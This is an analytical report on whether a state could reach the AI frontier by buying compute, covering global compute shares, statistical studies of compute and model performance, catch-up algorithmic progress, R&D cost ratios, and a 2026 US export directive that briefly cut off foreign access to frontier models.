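# Could national compute spending bring a state to the AI frontier within a few years?

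## What it would mean for a state to catch up

The most capable artificial intelligence models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. Other countries mostly rent access to these models over the internet or download open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run. A state could instead buy enough computing power to train a model of the same class at home. Whether that could work within about two to five years depends on the role computing power plays in making a model and on what the government means by catching up, which can refer to quite different goals.

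In this report, the *frontier* is the level of the most capable models at a given moment, including models their developers have not released. *Compute* is computing power used for AI, measured either in chips or in the operations they perform.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before a developer commits to training a large model, its researchers train many smaller ones with different designs, data mixtures and settings. They see which changes help and extrapolate to sizes that are too expensive to train often. The compute used for these trials is called experiment compute.

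The next step is pretraining, in which the network receives trillions of fragments of text and code and predicts each next fragment. After every batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. This takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, so a model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

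Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or computer work, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts. Developers seldom publish how much compute it uses relative to pretraining, so outside estimates of the compute used to train recent models are less certain than they look. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together make up the training run, the long computation that produces the finished model.

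The developer then deploys the model. Running a finished model is called inference, and every answer takes compute. An agent that works for hours on a piece of software uses far more compute than a chatbot does to write a reply.

A government that budgets only for one big training run leaves out most of what a frontier developer uses compute for. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. Experiments probably took most of the research and development half. Epoch AI found that they used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did in 2024, and other laboratories show the same pattern. A follower may need fewer experiments than a leader, because the leader's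 products already show what is possible, but it is much harder to say how many fewer.

### Units for compute and for ability

Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10²³ FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a US rule of January 2025 that would have placed export controls on the parameters of closed models once their training compute reached 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The next administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect.

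Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would supply the same computing capacity. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, but in practice it reaches perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

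Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying raw compute by the efficiency of the methods. If a new training recipe needs a third of the operations for the same result, a developer who knows it triples its effective compute without buying more chips, while one who doesn't has to make up the difference with more hardware.

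Ability is harder to put on a scale than compute. Single benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so an old model and a new one may have no informative test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this with a statistical model that places models and benchmarks on one line. Its practical product is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model gets an ability *a*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The expected score is then

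1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

which is 50% when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fitting procedure picks the values that best reproduce all the observed scores at once.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

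### One pair of models, two gaps

People usually state a gap in months, but they can count it in two ways, which can give different numbers. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level.

Suppose the frontier stands at 160 on the ECI and gains 20 points a year, while a follower stands at 150 and gains 10. The frontier passed 150 half a year ago, so the backward-looking gap is 6 months. The follower needs a year to reach 160, so the forward-looking gap is 12 months. The backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast because it depends on how fast the follower will move.

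Real models show the same divergence. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates a score of about 155.5 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, and about 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched that April. American models had reached Kimi K3's level roughly five months before it, but the trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 only in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch and nearly eight after Kimi K3's. These estimates are uncertain (the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score alone runs from 153.9 to 158.2), and the faster trend lines for individual Chinese companies shorten the eleven months to about nine.

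Launch dates also make a follower look slightly closer to the frontier than it is, because outsiders can only measure the gap from when a developer announces a model. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

### Three goals

The least demanding goal is to match today's best model. That target is fixed, and it gets easier to reach as algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed, chips get cheaper, and techniques spread through papers, published models and people who change jobs. But a state might well reach it and still be falling behind. In the invented example above, the follower reaches 160 after a year, as planned, but the frontier is at 180 by then. The backward-looking gap has grown from six months to twelve.

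A second goal is to be what the industry calls a fast follower, keeping a steady lag of, say, nine months. The state then has to improve as fast as the frontier every year for as long as it wants to keep its place, so one large purchase is not enough. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a state that buys 1% of the world's new AI compute this year must buy 2.5 times as much next year to stay at 1%, and about 39 times this year's amount four years from now. Falling prices per operation absorb part of the increase, but the cost of the leading edge still grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

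Matching the moving frontier requires even more. To close a 10-point gap in three years with a leader that gains 20 points a year, the follower must gain more than 23 points a year, despite starting with fewer chips and less experience. Meanwhile, the leader is trying hard to widen the gap.

A state could therefore reach a fixed target without being able to keep its lag behind the leader from growing, or to reach parity. Much of the confident disagreement in this debate comes from people answering questions about different goals. The main constraint may also differ between goals. A single purchase of chips and electricity gets a state much of the way to a fixed target. Holding a lag requires a supply of chips that grows every year and an organisation able to turn them into better models. Parity also requires some advantage the leader lacks, unless the leader slows down.

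### Who holds the world's compute

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have about 18%. The US share has been rising. Using the same Epoch data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, about 18%, when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, because so many of its chips are slower models.

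These figures are based mainly on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The records miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up around a third of China's total, though its range is very wide. This gap matters less for countries such as Canada or Japan, which can buy chips openly.

But a data centre in Europe or the Gulf may belong to an American company that decides who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Germany, Japan and France used to matter in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI described their roles as marginal in a May 2025 survey of large AI clusters.

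Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. About 18 per cent of that, or three million, was in countries outside the US and China. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, so the two companies together were using about as much AI compute as existed in all those countries. This comparison is rough because it mixes datasets and dates, and the estimate for OpenAI alone could be off by a quarter or more. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

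The five largest frontier developers (the others are Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used around six million H100-equivalents, a bit over a third of Stanford's world total. Epoch AI also concludes that most AI compute probably goes outside this group. A rich newcomer could in principle bid for that compute, but the leaders are bidding too, and their share is growing. Epoch AI expects that once the leaders have absorbed much of the world's supply, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips. That could slow the frontier, which would make it easier for a follower to catch up.

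### Why governments ask: the directive of June 2026

Renting access costs far less than any of this, and for most purposes it gets a country a better model than it could train. But the supplier's government can restrict that access, as became clear in June 2026. In the week of 8 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5, which was available only to a restricted group because of what it could do in cyberattacks. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, required it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

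Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company's account that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", and a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic employees without US citizenship. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, notes the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

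The government justified the order on national security grounds. Anthropic said the government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, a problem the company described as narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order at the time. The public therefore knows its contents mostly from Anthropic and legal commentary.

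Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the department dropped the requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The Free Press Journal reported that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the bypass technique in more than 99% of cases, and that government testers had examined it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, after an interruption of nineteen days.

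Washington kept control over access afterwards. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC's sources, that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who received their most sensitive cybersecurity models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but those sources disagreed. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

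The episode showed that a producing state can withdraw a frontier model within a day, without published criteria and with no exception for allies. It did not show that Washington would keep an ally out for years, and customers had the previous generation of models throughout. A government that mainly fears another nineteen-day withdrawal could keep an open-weight model running on its own chips without training one itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend roughly this, together with negotiated guarantees of access, and judge that only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace. A government that fears being permanently behind has a reason to want parity or a steady lag behind the frontier. To reduce its dependence, it would then be buying chips that are mostly American designs and whose export Washington also controls.

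## Statistical studies of compute and model performance

Existing models provide some evidence of what a state would get for its money, because researchers know or can estimate how much compute many of them used and how well they perform. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The "secret sauce" is whatever lets one developer get better performance than another from the same compute. If it has little effect, a newcomer with enough chips should do about as well as the incumbents.

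In their study's best-known result, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The finding is much narrower than the claim that chips alone would get a government 80 to 90% of the way to the frontier, though a government could easily read it that way.

### How the study works

Each model needed a score and a compute figure. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a large set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. For compute, Mertens and colleagues used the standard rule of six operations per parameter per fragment of training text. They then fitted this equation to the data:

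ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here *y* is the score as a fraction and *C* is training compute. The left side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. The period term is the same for all models released in the same window (there are three, each nine to twelve months long), so it picks up methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term is the same for all models from one company and represents its secret sauce. The residual is the part of an individual model's log-odds score that the other terms don't explain.

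The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%, and a score of 80% to about 90%.

Because the terms add up, any of them can be converted into compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by 0.79 log-odds, and models in the last window score 0.69 log-odds higher than models of the same size in the first. A developer in the first window would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match the performance of its own model of the same size in the last. A newcomer gets much of this gain just by starting later.

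The same conversion puts DeepSeek, a Chinese company, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at about 60 times. The estimates are least precise for the companies a state would most want to catch. OpenAI's coefficient implies that it is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is nearly as large as the coefficient, so the 95% range runs from roughly five times *less* efficient to more than 500 times more. Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have similarly wide ranges. The study gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but its estimates are too imprecise to show how large the leaders' advantage is.

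### What the percentages are shares of

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, more than any other factor Mertens and colleagues identified. The developer explains about 14% and the release period about 7%, while 47% is unexplained. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. Mertens and colleagues put the developer's share at 14 to 18% in their summary, but it reaches 34% when they split the major developers' models by size.

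The 80 to 90% figure is about individual models. Mertens and colleagues took the top scorer in the first window, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top scorer in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the terms of the equation and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. This calculation is quite different from the one behind the 32% figure, though the abstract makes them sound similar by describing the result as a share of "performance differences".

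Compute's share also depends on the starting point. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation needs some minimum amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that minimum is near 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run that a single H100 could finish in under an hour. The 88% therefore covers the whole range from a toy model to GPT-4.5. A state planning a serious project would care about the upper end of that range. If the minimum is 10²⁵ FLOP, the same coefficients give compute a share of about two thirds.

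Comparing Llama 2 70B directly with GPT-4.5 avoids this problem. The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds. In the study's breakdown, a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared algorithmic progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. Model-specific effects subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did, after adjusting for who made each model and when.

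Well below the frontier, methods matter much more. The least compute a major developer used to train a model that scored 15% fell 50-fold over the period, from about 10²³·¹ FLOP to 10²¹·⁴. With small developers included, the drop is close to 8,000-fold. This is encouraging for a state that only wants to reach a fixed level, but 15% was already an easy target in January 2023. The 50-fold figure also overstates the drop, because the later model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger one, and its compute figure leaves out the larger model's training.

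### Weak points in the data

MMLU-Pro mostly tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice exam questions. Governments worry about losing access to models that write software and work for hours as agents, and an exam score is weak evidence of how well a model does either. GPT-4.5 had already reached 84.6%, so the test also has little room left to separate the best models.

A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute the models use while answering. Including them reduces the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor.

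Reasoning has since become standard at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Although reasoning also uses a lot of compute, this new method seems to have more than doubled the rate of progress just as the study's data were coming to an end.

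The compute figures are less reliable than the scores. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts or training data sizes, so for 16 models the study relies on outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. GPT-4.5's figure is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times that of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, and β stays the same, compute's contribution to the rise since Llama 2 70B falls from 2.9 to 2.2 log-odds. That is still by far the largest contribution, but it no longer accounts for the whole gain.

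Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates and again found that compute mattered most. The top model in that version is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%, but its compute figure is probably wrong. The study gives it 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about sixteen times the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. The study probably counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one fragment of text. The rule of six gives the study's figure only with the full 671 billion.

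The choice of compute figure matters because DeepSeek is the obvious example for a state with limited compute to follow. With the study's figure, compute contributes 1.5 log-odds to the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, and shared algorithmic progress contributes 0.7. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, compute contributes about 0.6. That number is a rough estimate rather than a finding, since a proper correction would require refitting the whole equation with new figures for every model of this design. Even so, the check is weak evidence as it stands.

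The results also call for caution because most of the 809 entries are variants of the same models (211 base models account for 770 leaderboard entries), so the sample holds much less independent information than its size suggests. Another reason for caution is that β, among major developers, is 1.10 for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half, so ten times the compute produces less than half as much improvement among the larger models. Applying the study's conversion formula to the larger half gives a shared algorithmic gain of about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. That half contains only 61 models and the estimate is noisy, but these are the models most like the one a state would want to build.

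When Mertens and colleagues used competition mathematics problems instead of MMLU-Pro, compute's share for the top models was somewhat lower, at 73 to 75%, and the shared gain was 11-fold. They found compute to be the largest factor on both tests, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the test, the sample and the compute estimates, so a budget shouldn't rest on them.

### Why one training run costs less than competing

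All these figures cover only the compute that went into a released model, as news reports about a model's "cost" usually do. That cost is the run's total FLOP divided by the FLOP a chip performs per hour, multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million H100-hours if the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, which would cost roughly $700 million at $2 an hour.

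Developers spend far more on the work leading up to a final training run than on the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of its released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total spending from the documents the companies filed before going public, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the published models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

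The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research, and models the companies never released. At the same ratios, a state that spent $700 million on its final run would spend between $3 billion and $7 billion on research compute.

Data from the three companies don't show how many of these experiments a follower can skip. If it can skip a lot of them, for instance by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the company's total still includes the research behind them.

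The ratios compare spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of operations would probably be higher than its share of spending. A state would still have to pay for the idle time.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original papers, how much compute the experiments behind each one took. Many of the innovations required little compute. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all its experiments, which a single H100 could repeat in a little over a day.

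Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they compute the same result more efficiently, which can be checked without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many chips, was developed on machines with a combined peak speed of about 50 H100s. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100s. On this evidence, a shortage of chips would not stop a middle-sized country from inventing useful methods.

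Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the number required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Many governments could afford that, at least for a few projects at a time.

Barnett's figures and OpenAI's spending are compatible because they measure different parts of the work. Barnett counted the experiments in papers about ideas that succeeded. The count leaves out failed attempts, early exploration, reinforcement learning, closed developers' unpublished work and, in most cases, later tests of whether an idea still helps in a much larger model. Coming up with a good idea can take little compute, but finding out which of many plausible ideas still work at the scale of a frontier run takes a lot. A newcomer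 can read about all 36 innovations for free, but it has to do its own testing for anything the leaders haven't published.

Spending at the leading companies now far exceeds the 2024 figures. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research and development compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that compute for all purposes cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, compute and infrastructure together came to nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of that pays for serving customers, whose fees help cover it. A state without customers could avoid this expense but would also lack the income.

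### How fast the target is growing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of four to six. Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, mostly because AI chips now deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The usual way of pricing a training run, which goes back to work Epoch AI published in 2024, is to spread the price of the chips and servers over their useful life, charge the run for the share it uses, and add the cost of electricity.

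At these rates, delay raises the cost of matching the frontier. A very large data centre takes about two years to build. If the trend holds, frontier runs will by then be 25 times larger and cost about 12 times as much as today's. A project designed for today's runs would therefore be well short of the frontier when it opened. Waiting would help a state that only wants to match today's best model, since the same computing power would cost less than half as much after two years.

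The trend is not a reliable guide much beyond that point. At growth of 3.5 times a year, a $700 million training run would cost more than $350 billion after five years. Training compute has also been growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI describes the growth on its trend page as set to continue through 2030, but notes elsewhere that the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

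The trend towards larger training runs has already broken once, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Epoch AI expects run sizes to return to the trend, perhaps only briefly, and points out that companies kept building data centres in the meantime. They now have more spare compute relative to the size of their runs, so a slowdown in published run sizes may hide a growing lead in compute for other work.

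For a follower, the leaders' total compute is therefore probably a better guide than the size of their largest training run. Epoch AI finds that compute spending is also rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI.

### What the data cannot show about a newcomer

Investors and parent companies gave the biggest compute budgets to teams that had already built good models, so compute was not randomly assigned in these data. Those teams also kept learning as their budgets grew. The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' equation controls for differences in skill that stay constant over time. But if a company's skill improves while its compute grows, β will include some of the benefit of that skill and overstate the effect of compute.

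Experiments create the same problem, because the data include only the compute used to train each released model. Companies with larger final runs have generally also run more experiments, collected better data and hired more people, so some of the apparent effect of a larger run comes from this other work. A state that bought the run without the rest should expect a gain of less than the 0.79 log-odds that the equation predicts for each tenfold increase in compute.

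Other biases might make the equation too pessimistic. Random errors in the compute figures tend to push β towards zero. The small developers in the sample are also mostly a poor guide to a national project, which could hire experienced researchers and start from everything published so far. It is unclear which of these biases is larger.

The equation also has no developer term for an organisation that doesn't exist yet. A new national laboratory might use its compute about as well as a typical small developer, or as well as Microsoft, which by the study's estimate would need only about a sixtieth as much compute for the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. An established developer can set aside a disappointing model and try again, but a state that has spent its budget on one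 large run may not be able to. The sample probably understates the risk of a disappointing model, because companies don't usually release their failures.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether compute would be enough to bring a state to the frontier. The useful cases for that question are developers whose budgets jumped from almost nothing to frontier scale. The sample has one clear example, xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Its estimated efficiency is about 13 times that of a small developer, but the margin of error is so wide that it might have no advantage at all.

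## Theories of whether a follower's gap closes or widens

Few newcomers have had frontier-scale budgets, so much of the debate about catching up relies on theory. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, which helps followers, but the same methods also help the leaders advance. Whether the gap closes or widens depends on a few growth rates.

### Two formulas

Suppose a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute. To reach the leader's present level today, it would need as much compute as the leader has. But better methods cut that requirement by a factor of *a* every year, while the follower's own compute grows by a factor of *c*. After *t* years, the requirement is 1/aᵗ of the leader's present compute, and the follower has cᵗ/R of it. Setting the two equal gives

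t = ln R / (ln a + ln c)

With a tenfold gap and no growth in the follower's compute (c = 1), *t* is about 2.1 years if *a* is 3 and about 7 months if *a* is 60. Gaps of 10 to 100 times are realistic. For example, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have had about a seventeenth of OpenAI's compute.

| Years to reach the leader's present level | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
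|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less compute, no growth | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 times less, tripling each year | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 times less, no growth | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 times less, tripling each year | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

These times leave out building the data centre, working out which methods to use, and the training run itself.

Matching the leader's compute is a different problem, because the leader's compute grows too. If it grows by a factor of *g* a year, a follower that wants to draw level within T years must grow by

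g × R^(1/T)

each year. With R = 10, T = 3 and a leader that triples its compute every year (roughly the growth in OpenAI's compute spending), the follower must grow about 6.5-fold a year, or 270-fold in all. Tenfold of that closes the original gap, and the other 27-fold keeps up with the leader. Allowing five years instead of three lowers the yearly rate to about 4.8-fold but raises the total to more than 2,400-fold.

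The rate *a* doesn't appear in this formula because methods available to everyone help the leader as much as the follower. If the leader's methods improve tenfold a year and the follower's fivefold, the follower's chips must grow at twice the leader's rate, about 13-fold a year, for it to catch up in effective compute.

The first formula gives the lag for a fast follower that grows at the leader's pace. If *a* is 10 and both sides triple their compute each year, a tenfold gap is a lag of about eight months. A state that made one purchase and no more would reach today's frontier after a year, but its backward-looking gap would by then have grown from eight months to twelve. After three years, the gap would be about twenty months.

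### How fast the compute requirement falls

The quantity *a* measures what researchers call catch-up algorithmic progress. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows the goal is achievable and may be able to learn from the leader's model.

The standard figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, its author identified the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and measured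 how fast the compute fell. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. The author's overall best guess was 20-fold, lower than the figure in the title, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show why the high figures are at least plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so each use takes extra compute, which offsets some of the saving in training.

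Critics object mainly to the method. Each line rests on a handful of models, and the slopes for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which would be a 240-million-fold improvement if annualized. A line that starts from an inefficient model will also be too steep, although dropping two models suspected of this, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, only lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports results from 2-fold to 400-fold for a similar calculation, with a median near 10, and describes the calculation as quite unreliable. The two sides may be fairly close, since one critic of the 60-fold estimate still forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year.

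Other approaches mostly give lower numbers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks models can complete, though a key parameter comes from only two model families. The shared 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues' data is equivalent to three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold, but it holds data and model size fixed, so it excludes better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind most of the improvement.

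Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, which seems a reasonable summary of poor evidence. At any rate in that range, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches today's frontier within three and a half years without buying more chips. A follower with a hundredth could need more than six and a half years.

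Small followers may also face a lower *a* than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs experimentally and finds that the biggest gains grow with scale. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two such changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both are public, so a state that bought a lot of compute would get their full benefit. But the evidence for this is thin, because it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

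### Inventing, copying and distilling

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using that compute more efficiently. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and only invention could take the follower past the frontier.

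Epoch AI expects the leaders, if anyone, to innovate faster, because they can test far more ideas, and at larger scale. Google and OpenAI produced modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models. A shortage of compute also encourages invention. DeepSeek developed a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm and a form of attention that uses less memory, and a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

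Followers have had more success by copying. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, probably with about half the training compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

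Language models followed a similar pattern. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took little compute, so the tenfold figure is uncertain.

These cases show that a follower can quickly learn what a leader has discovered. But even a follower that learned every secret on release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing their methods. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of its announcement.

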